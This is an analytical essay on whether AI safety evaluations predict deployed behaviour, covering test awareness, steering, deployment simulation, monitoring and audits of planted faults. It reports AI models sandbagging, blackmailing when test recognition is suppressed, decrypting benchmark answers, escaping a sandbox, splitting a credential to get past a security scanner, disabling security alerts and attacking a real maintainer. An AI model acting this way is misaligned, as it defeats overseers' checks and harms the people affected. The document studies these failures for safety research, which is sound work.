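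O3's verbalised awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during capabilities training, which came before any safety training and contained no alignment scenarios. In one test, metagaming increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase was not simply a result of the model writing more. OpenAI suggests that working out what a grader will reward helps a model score highly, so this kind of training may encourage metagaming in many models.

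A low rate of verbalised test recognition could mean that a model rarely recognises tests, or that it recognises them without writing it down. OpenAI could not tell which was true in a test where o3 had to record measurements above a permitted limit and had a strong incentive to falsify them. Late in capability training, o3 metagamed in 54.9% of samples and misbehaved in 95.2%. By release, after alignment training, these rates had fallen to 2.7% and 0.7%. The released model may have had better motives, or it may have learned to behave as graders wanted without writing down its reasoning.

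The fall from 43% to 16% between the GPT-5.5 checkpoint and GPT-5.6 Sol is ambiguous in the same way. The newer model may have stopped treating tests as special, which would be good news, or it may just mention them less often. Li and colleagues report that models without a written chain of thought mention tests in under 1% of runs, though they do not obviously behave as if they were unaware of being tested.

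How a model words its remarks about being tested can also affect how many are counted. During training, o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was grading it, which researchers noticed only after extensive reading by hand. An automated search for words like "test" would have missed these terms. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Opus 4.6, but according to a digest on Hugo Bowne's website, Anthropic attributed this mostly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, and less to any large change in how it reasoned about tests.

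Researchers can examine a model's internal states instead of relying on its words. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that this method showed Mythos recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour, with no sign of this in its written reasoning.

The 43% for Mythos 5.2 is also based on the model's internal states. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A 1 meant no sign that the model recognised a test. Scores from 2 to 5 meant that the signs were weak, or that the model recognised a test but nothing linked this to its behaviour. Only transcripts that scored 6 or more, where evidence linked recognition to a concrete choice, counted towards the 43%.

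The model may have recognised tests in more than 43% of the transcripts. The score also does not show how the model would have acted if it had not recognised them, because the judge infers a connection between recognition and behaviour from a single run.

### Removing recognition

Researchers can test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by altering that recognition while keeping everything else the same. OpenAI and Apollo did this in 2025 by editing a model's reasoning about being tested in scenarios where it could secretly break rules. Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025) explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing this reasoning increased covert misbehaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. Recognition was therefore making the model look better than it otherwise would have.

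Editing a model's reasoning gives much stronger evidence than a correlation between test awareness and good behaviour. Runs in which a model mentions a test may differ in other ways from runs in which it doesn't. For instance, a crude scenario might make the test more obvious and misbehaviour less tempting. Editing the reasoning within the same scenario removes that problem, although the edited text may be unlike anything the model would have written.

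Hobbhahn also reports that some of the alignment training in this work at least doubled evaluation awareness. This makes it harder to show that training has worked by the common method of running the same tests before and after. If misbehaviour falls while awareness rises, some of the improvement may come from the model recognising more tests, so a certifier who saw only the lower misbehaviour rate could overestimate the training's effect.

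Anthropic later used *steering*, which means changing a model's internal activations while it runs, to suppress a model's recognition that it was being tested. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that a manager who planned to shut it down was hiding an affair. Without steering, the model never blackmailed him, but its internal states contained the concepts "fake" and "made-up" before it began to answer. When researchers suppressed these concepts, it sometimes threatened to expose him, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*.

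A certifier relying on the original test would have recorded no blackmail. But the result does not show how often the model would blackmail someone in real use, because the scenario was still artificial even without the model's suspicion. Suppressing "fake" could also affect more than test recognition, since an email assistant needs the same concept to spot a forged invoice. Researchers can check for side effects by steering the model equally strongly in random directions. Nayan and colleagues did this with small open models and found that steering along directions linked to evaluation awareness affected three tasks, while random steering did not.

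Steering experiments show that recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) steered open-weight reasoning models towards and away from test awareness. Awareness sometimes led the models to try to pass the test, but it could also make them comply more readily with harmful requests when there seemed to be no real consequences.

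This reversal makes sense because, in the blackmail scenario, a model that suspects a test has reason to behave as it thinks a safety examiner would want. A model that takes a dangerous request for fiction may help on the assumption that nobody will be hurt. Test results could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in use.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

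Outsiders who cannot edit a model's reasoning or activations can still change its prompt. Nayan and colleagues gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open-weight models, sometimes adding a sentence about the situation. The models complied with 18.0% of requests on average without the added sentence, 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real.

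If models simply behaved better in tests than in real use, these two sentences should have had opposite effects. Their effects may have been similar because both indicated that the model's answer mattered. The result therefore only weakly supports Nayan and colleagues' conclusion that benchmark scores overstate safety, at least for this set of requests. Telling a model that a situation is real is also a poor substitute for actual use, since users rarely say so and the model may not believe them.

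Calling a situation hypothetical had a more worrying effect on some models, raising compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B. Across all the models and framings, only 21 of 140 effects were statistically significant. That number fell to one when Nayan and colleagues scored the answers by searching for keywords instead of having another model judge them.

A closer test of one small DeepSeek model used 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as either real or hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% in the real version to 10.7% in the hypothetical one, but clear compliance hardly changed, rising from 11.2% to 11.4%. Most of the difference was an increase in ambiguous answers. The model was less firm when the task was hypothetical, but this does not establish that it was much more dangerous.

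Another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), reports the most dramatic result for a recent frontier model in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, though it is also one of the least certain. The post tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a honeypot, a task that tempts the model to take a forbidden shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

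peralice describes the work as very tentative. It took a couple of days and tried one sentence in one environment. After another researcher commented, peralice also dropped the post's original title, which had called Fable 5.2 "very, very paranoid". The sentence may have worked partly as a reminder that conduct mattered, like the references to graders and real situations in the study of open models. A useful control would be a sentence saying that a real customer reviews the agent's behaviour. If this had the same effect, the model might be responding to scrutiny in general, and not specifically to a test.

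Even so, a certifier whose prompt said the task was a benchmark would have recorded a cheating rate about a fifth of the 34% found when the prompt did not say so. The 34% is not a rate for real use either, because the honeypot was still a test.

peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated on only about 10% of runs across a wider benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. At first, some of the remaining cases looked like mistakes by the grader. On closer reading, the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid a material difference in what the code did. It also exploited flaws in a public coding task that was not designed as a honeypot. This suggests that Fable 5.2 may have learned to avoid recognisable traps without becoming equally honest elsewhere, though a single ordinary task is too little to establish that.

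### When recognition leads to worse behaviour

Sometimes a model recognises a test and cheats on it. BrowseComp measures whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking this test and decrypted the answers. In these cases, a correct answer showed that the model could obtain the answer, but not that it could find the information by searching. Behavioural tests usually provide good evidence that a model has a capability, but even that evidence depends on how the model got its result.

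A model can also recognise a test and still commit the misconduct that the test is designed to catch. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo found the highest rate of verbalised evaluation awareness it had seen when it evaluated Meta's Muse Spark. The model named Apollo in its reasoning and described scenarios as classic honeypots. It still took covert actions and sandbagged to protect its chances of deployment.

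OpenAI studied this incentive in a question-and-answer test. The prompt told o3 that it was being evaluated and would not be deployed if it scored above a threshold. In a second version, it would not be deployed if it scored below the threshold. Over capability training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, where the model had a reason to score low. A certifier who measures awareness in routine, low-stakes tests may therefore underestimate it in the tests that decide whether a model can be sold.

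In the version that rewarded low scores, metagaming rose from 23.5% late in capability training to 54.5% in the released o3, while misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. But misbehaviour did not always rise with metagaming. In another test, o3 answered a private survey that would determine what powers it received, then had to give a copy to a safety board that would reject power-seeking answers. Its reasoning about oversight increased during training, but its misbehaviour rate ended close to where it started.

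One explanation for these mixed results is that a model's behaviour depends on what it infers the test rewards. OpenAI points out that a model could correctly identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which models underperformed when a test seemed to be about safety and did better when it seemed to be about capabilities. If this is common, a certifier needs to establish both whether the model recognised a test and what kind of test it took it to be.

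### The missing estimate for Mythos 5.2

cheema argues that Anthropic has put serious effort into measuring how often its models recognise tests but has published little about what recognition does to their behaviour. The Mythos 5.2 system card gives the 43% figure but, in cheema's reading, hardly any estimate of whether awareness makes the model act better or worse, or by how much. cheema also criticises the card's wording and incomplete results, which make even the frequency of awareness unclear.

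This objection is fair, because a reader who learns that recognition seemed to influence a choice in 43% of transcripts knows the results need some adjustment but not in which direction. Awareness might have prevented serious misconduct in many of those transcripts, or it might have led mostly to harmless choices, such as remarking that a scenario looked artificial. The blackmail experiment with Sonnet 4.5 shows that Anthropic has a method for investigating which of these happened.

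Other results for Mythos 5.2 show why the missing estimate matters. Anthropic tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Test recognition might explain some of this improvement, since the awareness score rose from 35% for Mythos 5.1 to 43% for Mythos 5.2.

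Test awareness probably does not fully explain why models stay inside the sandbox. Opus 5.5 had an awareness score of 36%, almost the same as Mythos 5.1, but left the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios. If awareness were the main reason for staying inside, the two models should have behaved more alike. The comparison is rough because the awareness scores come from different tests, and the models may respond differently when they recognise a test. Repeating the sandbox scenarios with recognition suppressed would give a much better answer.

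Anthropic accepts that frequent suspicion of tests makes Mythos 5.2's real-world behaviour harder to predict, and it also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company also accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect. These admissions came before cheema's criticism and do not supply the missing estimate. cheema's post of 12 November 2026 had no comments that day.

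METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 and named evaluation awareness as its main concern with the alignment assessment. METR answered "Uncertain" when asked whether it agreed that the model could not hide misaligned goals. It considered artificial honeypots less informative when a model can recognise them, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

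### Reconciling the results

Models that are better at recognising tests do not reliably change their behaviour more. Nayan and colleagues compared their measures of awareness across models and found only one significant correlation out of 15, which was between how well a model detected tests and how it responded to framing. A certifier therefore cannot use a model's AUROC to correct its safety score.

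Some results appear to conflict because the experiments had different starting points. Telling Fable 5.1 about the benchmark had little effect, which could mean that being tested did not influence its behaviour. It could equally mean that the model already suspected a test and cheated anyway, so the extra sentence gave it no new information. Suppressing recognition would help distinguish these explanations. If cheating stayed near 57%, recognition probably had little effect on that task, but a large change would mean that the model had been responding to its own suspicion of a test.

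A certifier could repeat the 200 clean runs in the simulated payments office with test recognition suppressed, then again with equally strong steering in an unrelated direction as a control. Suppose the model misused the administrator's password in 20 of the runs with recognition suppressed but in none of the control runs. The original clean record would then have depended on the model recognising the test, and the certifier should not use it to support a claim about real use.

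If the model never misused the password in any of the three conditions, the certifier could be more confident that the clean record was not due to the model recognising the test. But the steering might have only partly removed that recognition. Only the developer of a closed frontier model can steer it or let a certifier do so. Even with that access, the simulated office would have no real customers, and a real office might present opportunities for misuse that nobody had thought to simulate.

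## Comparing test results with behaviour in real use

The most direct way to find out whether a test predicts a model's behaviour is to compare the test results with what the same model does in real use. Outsiders can rarely do this, because developers hold the records of real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compares how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in deployment.

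### A test of respecting warnings

The study concerns agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. Partway through a task, an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. For instance, an agent clearing disk space might find a note saying that another team still needs the folder it is about to delete. The real cases came from de-identified records of Codex, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site that reported the study's figures.

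All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they wrote that they were being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. They usually recognised the test but behaved worse in it, whereas people tend to fear that models will behave better when they know they are being tested.

How a model interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resisting *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. The overall rate was 46.1%. An agent that expects such an attack has reason to distrust any text telling it to stop, so it may have ignored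 a genuine warning to be safe.

These rates alone do not establish that the guess caused the behaviour, because a clear warning might make the test's purpose easier to guess and also be easier to obey. Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one moved success substantially in opposite directions. This is good evidence that framing matters. However, telling an agent that a test is about respecting warnings is close to telling it to respect them. An agent that works this out by itself may not respond as strongly.

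Wrong guesses may not explain the whole gap. The success rates for correct and opposite guesses differ by 38.5 points, barely more than the largest gap. If those rates held for every model, the model with the largest gap would have had to guess wrong nearly every time. Harder test cases could explain some of the gap, since the researchers could only approximately match them to real ones.

According to Infobae, the researchers say the small sample also limits the conclusions. All the evidence comes from one developer and concerns one behaviour, so it does not show that a similar gap exists for other behaviours, such as deceiving users. The recognition figures also include only cases in which a model put its awareness into words.

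### What the gap does to each position

The result weakens one of the sceptics' worries, since a certifier cannot assume that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. But it supports their broader complaint that a test score may not measure conduct in use, because the same model would have scored differently if it had interpreted the test differently. It hardly affects their argument about hidden objectives, because a model can ignore a warning by mistake, and a model with a hidden objective might still respect every ordinary warning.

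People who want to keep behavioural tests can point out that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in production. OpenAI highlighted this in a later post about how it measures alignment. A test with this property is useful for comparing models or checking whether a new version has become worse.

However, a certificate usually needs a rate, which a ranking does not provide. If a seventh model scored 50% in the test and its gap fell within the range of the other six, it would respect warnings between about 60% and 87% of the time in real use. Even the ranking could be wrong for a particular pair of models. Because the gaps differ by up to 27 points, a model that led another by 15 points in the test could still do worse in practice.

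All six models did better in real use than in the test. Treating the test as a cautious estimate would be safe only if future models also made similar mistakes about its purpose. A model that guessed the purpose correctly might obey the warning because it expected to be graded, then ignore a similar warning in real use.

There is some evidence that models can appear safer when they know the purpose of a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), one sentence telling models about an alignment test made all 20 of them, from 13 developer families, less willing to start a war. The sentence changed the pattern of their judgments as well as the average, so an evaluator could not recover their ordinary answers by subtracting a fixed amount. The experiment compared two prompts, not a test with real use, but the result fits the idea that models respond to what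 they think is being tested.

Fable 5.2 cheated less when given a sentence about a benchmark, which is harder to reconcile with the finding that merely announcing an evaluation changes nothing. One explanation is that peralice told the model that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour, which gives away part of the objective. Anthropic's models may also respond differently from OpenAI's. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between tests and real use.

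### Simulating deployment before release

Test results can be compared with real use only once people are using a model, but a certifier may have to decide before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by placing a new model in conversations that people have already had with an older one. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps.

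1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the older model, from which software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers do not yet track.
4. Another model grades the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour, following fixed instructions. The share it flags becomes the forecast for real use.
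5. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Most safety tests lack a final step in which their results are compared with behaviour in real use. If a developer forecasts five incidents per 100,000 replies, data from real use can show whether that forecast was wrong.

Williams and colleagues tried the simulation method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. They compared it with a set of difficult prompts that had previously made models misbehave. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 comparable cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in seven. The simulation's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

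The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A certifier relying on the forecast would have wrongly approved the model under a limit of ten cases per 100,000. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real product, some of which the researchers have since fixed.

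A simpler way to forecast is to assume that every rate will stay as it was for the previous model. Simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but not on average. It did better where rates had changed considerably, which is where a certifier most needs a forecast.

Williams and colleagues registered a set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then revised them after the release but before looking at the results. They later corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the results, so they say the forecasts' advantage over the difficult prompts should not count as confirmatory evidence.

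The evidence on whether models recognise tests is stronger. GPT-5.2 generated the conversations used for the table below. Separate copies of the model then judged whether each conversation was a test, and monitors read the model's reasoning.

| What researchers measured | Real ChatGPT use | Simulated deployment | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that GPT-5.2 classified as tests when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
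| Reasoning that mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% |

On all three measures, simulation came much closer to real use than the scheming tests did. But this was a favourable case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself. A new model might notice that the earlier replies were not in its style. The data also excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so they may not represent the uses that a foreign government cares about most.

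An independent certifier also has the problem of getting hold of the conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, argue that governments and independent researchers need ways to evaluate models under realistic conditions. One possible source is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to its release. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

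WildChat data also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%. This accuracy is useful for roughly checking a developer's claims, but too low to decide a close case. Nobody has yet shown that public data work as well for agents.

### When the simulation gives itself away

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. If a new model runs a command the old one never ran, the original record contains no response to it. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues have another language model make up the response.

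This simulator has access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and past responses to similar commands. It also has read-only access to some network services. The researchers used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex. They showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

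Even so, small inconsistencies can expose the simulation. If an agent deletes a file and the simulator still lists it an hour later, the agent may conclude that its actions have no real consequences, even though the task came from a real user. OpenAI accepts that such inconsistencies can influence behaviour, and that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. The judge in the realism test was based on GPT-5.4, so its failure to detect the simulation is weak evidence that more capable models would also fail.

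The UK's AI Security Institute has already met this problem. In July 2026, during one of its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the incident with simulated tool responses and ran several models through it. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

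In the original incident, Mythos 5 had made the reverse mistake, calling the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In the reconstruction, the researchers tested how firmly it held this belief by adding up to 16 pieces of information to its summary of its earlier work. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said that an attack would harm a real person when asked directly, but it kept attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

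A certifier who only asked Mythos 5 about the situation would have received increasingly reassuring answers. The incident also makes it harder to excuse a model's bad conduct in a simulation by saying it knew nobody would be hurt, since a model can be wrong about that. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

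The warning study complicates this advice, because some of the failures it recorded probably happened when models misread the test. A certifier would need to ask whether models could make the same mistake in real use. They plausibly could, since in up to 23.5% of real Codex cases, some models wrote that they were being tested.

### Failures that no test covered

A test can also miss a problem because it never creates the conditions in which the problem appears. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work by itself for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it behaved in ways that existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

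In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest rules called for submitting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and made the public submission. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

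In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential to access other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never read it whole. The model openly said it did this to get past the scanner.

The earlier tests may have missed this behaviour because they suited models that worked for shorter periods and stopped when they met an obstacle. A test that ends after 20 minutes cannot catch a model that breaks out after an hour, even if the test is realistic and test recognition is suppressed. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model recognised the tests and behaved well because of them, which nothing in this account suggests.

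OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that follows whole sessions and can pause them. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

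This is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence about the model with its safeguards than about the model alone. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing and for describing the failures in detail, but objects that a model that will get round restrictions to finish its task is still misaligned, even if safeguards make incidents rarer. The replays cannot settle this, because they cover situations OpenAI already knew about.

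### What monitoring can and cannot supply

People discovered the long-horizon failures by watching the model do substantial work with real tools. Deployment monitoring can provide more of this kind of evidence than any examiner could invent. It may also be the only way to detect a model that behaves well until it finds proof that a situation is real.

Evidence from real use comes late, however. OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method in their own entries. This did little harm, but a leaked password or a working cyberattack would be harder to withdraw. Limited internal use provides some of this evidence earlier, but OpenAI cautions that its findings may not apply in other settings, because internal use reflects how its own researchers work.

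Monitoring also takes a long time to reveal rare failures. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing among the first million. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about their simulations and suggest sampling risky situations more heavily, then correcting for this in the estimate. That would not help with a failure that depends on a new ability never used in older conversations. Users and tasks also change during monitoring, so fewer incidents may not mean that the model has improved.

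A clean record is also weaker evidence if the monitor misses incidents. Suppose a monitor watches 100,000 tasks and raises no alarm. If it catches every incident, the certifier can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in 100,000. If it catches only one incident in five, the limit rises to about 15 in 100,000. This calculation assumes the monitor misses incidents at random, but the monitor may instead miss the ones that matter most.

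Mythos 5 is an example of this danger, because its mistaken reasoning made an attack look like part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed similar conduct in an incident at the company, since the model's reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions. Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests.

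An agent can disable its monitor by accident. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security alerts and turned them off.

Safeguards create a further difficulty because they hide what a model would have done without them. If the real payments office requires a manager to approve every use of the administrator's password, a year without a theft may be due to the manager. The office can count how often the model asked for approval when it should not have, but this does not show what the model would do if it could use the password without approval. Removing the approval requirement to find out would put customers' money at risk.

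## Evidence from inside the model and from planted faults

Tests and monitoring record what a model does. To rule out a hidden objective, a certifier also needs evidence about why the model does it, and interpretability researchers look for that evidence in the model's activations. Nobody knows a frontier model's true objectives, so the researchers check their methods on *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known fault. In an *auditing game*, investigators who have not been told the fault try to find it.

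### Four ways of looking inside

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers collect activations from runs in which the model was honest and runs in which it deceived someone, then find a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. They can apply the same sum to new runs. In the simulated payments office, a probe could support the claim that a known sign of deception was absent while the model wrote its reports. But a probe needs labelled examples, so researchers can only use it to look for something they already have in mind.

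A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) can reveal things nobody thought to look for. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The SAE is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a small number of active "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept. For example, an SAE might support the claim that the model was processing the idea of being shut down while it handled a routine payment. Somebody still has to label each feature, and the label may be wrong.

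*Activation patching* tests whether particular activations help to cause a behaviour. Researchers copy them from one run into another and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose the model misuses the administrator's password only after reading that staff will replace the model on Friday. If copying one layer's activations into a run without that message also produces the misuse, that layer helps to cause it. The test does not rule out other mechanisms that could produce the same behaviour.

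Researchers can also compare a model before and after safety training. If an internal structure linked to refusing dangerous requests appears only in the later version, the training probably produced it. The comparison does not show that training removed everything dangerous.

All four methods are better at showing that something is present than that it is absent, so internal evidence needs a detection rate just as behavioural tests do.

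### Who found the hidden objective

The best-known auditing game comes from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, the automated graders used in training, have 52 biases (all invented), such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, and it also exploited the other five. This gave them good reason to think it had a general objective of doing whatever the graders rate highly. They also trained it never to admit having this objective.

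Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. The fourth had no access to the training data. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the small set of training documents that described the biases.

Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as a case where teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed the team without data. They credit the tools for the difference, but Anthropic attributes it to the data. The fastest team used an SAE and needed only one researcher for 90 minutes, but Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the team's prompt worked equally well.

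The SAE did better on a harder problem, explaining why the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the data for similar text returned only recipes. The SAE showed that features about grader bias were active while the model wrote the recipe, and switching those features on and off confirmed that they made the model add chocolate.

Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the results of four teams, and a real model may not have a few training documents that explain what is wrong with it. Still, the game suggests that access to the training data is at least as useful to a certifier as access to the activations.

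### Audits without internal tools

Some planted faults are fairly easy to find from behaviour alone. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts across about 700 scenarios. A human auditor used these transcripts to correctly separate the three saboteurs from two harmless models within two hours.

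The automated agent's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it averaged over thousands of them. A certifier who received only the summary would have missed two saboteurs whose sabotage was barely hidden. In one transcript, the model's reasoning even included a mention of a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and a question about whether the situation was a test.

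*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers compare tools on many faults. It contains 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

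An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per examination and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the investigator could use | Needs the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a conversation | No | 53.2% |
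| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words a second model supplies | No | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals, but they needed more than a normal chat window. Their advantage came from a second model that wrote varied prompts. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than chat. Steering models towards honesty did harm because it led them to confess to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

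Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

One reason is that an investigator can have the evidence and fail to use it. An SAE applied to a model that cheated on programming tests showed features about competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about coding. More capable investigators might do better.

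AuditBench also shows that detection rates depend heavily on how the fault was planted. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded with 51.3% of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of the hardest. If a certifier initially put the probability of misalignment at 5%, a clean audit would lower it to about 2.5% at the first detection rate but only to 3.9% at the second. Even these reductions assume no false alarms, which AuditBench does not measure because all its models have a planted behaviour.

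Sandbagging may be harder to find without internal access, since it shows up only as an apparent lack of ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) covered ten model organisms, and according to Sheshadri and colleagues, behavioural access alone was not enough to identify the ones that sandbagged. Probes and sparse autoencoders later looked promising, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, so the paper acknowledges that this is not strong evidence that the tools would have worked during the game. The game also had only one team of investigators, so it could not produce a detection rate.

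### The fault that Anthropic's audit missed

In Anthropic's most relevant failure, its alignment audit missed a model organism that planted bugs in code. The model planted them only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the case.

Anthropic gives good reasons not to overstate this. Its employees do not currently use models in a way that would trigger the behaviour, so a fault like this would cause no harm inside the company unless they changed how they work. Its deployment monitoring catches the bugs, and its training monitors flag the data used to create the fault.

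These reasons are weaker for an international certificate, which would cover organisations that Anthropic does not control. Anthropic considers the triggering conditions plausible in real use, and a customer could create them just by adding a memory file. The researchers chose a behaviour that an audit would find difficult to trigger, but did not train the model to conceal what it was doing. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi takes the result as confirmation that fairly simple strategies would let a misaligned model pass every evaluation, if it learned them in training without being caught. He still accepts Anthropic's assessment of Mythos itself.

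Anthropic says its audits succeeded in all the earlier exercises, but most of those were easier. The overt saboteurs were not trained to hide. In another exercise, Anthropic's automated agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, and one of the three it missed was a form of research sandbagging that looks like ordinary weakness. The game with the 52 biases was the only earlier exercise in which researchers had worked extensively to make the fault hard to discover. Anthropic has therefore found one and missed one of the faults that were chosen or designed to be difficult.

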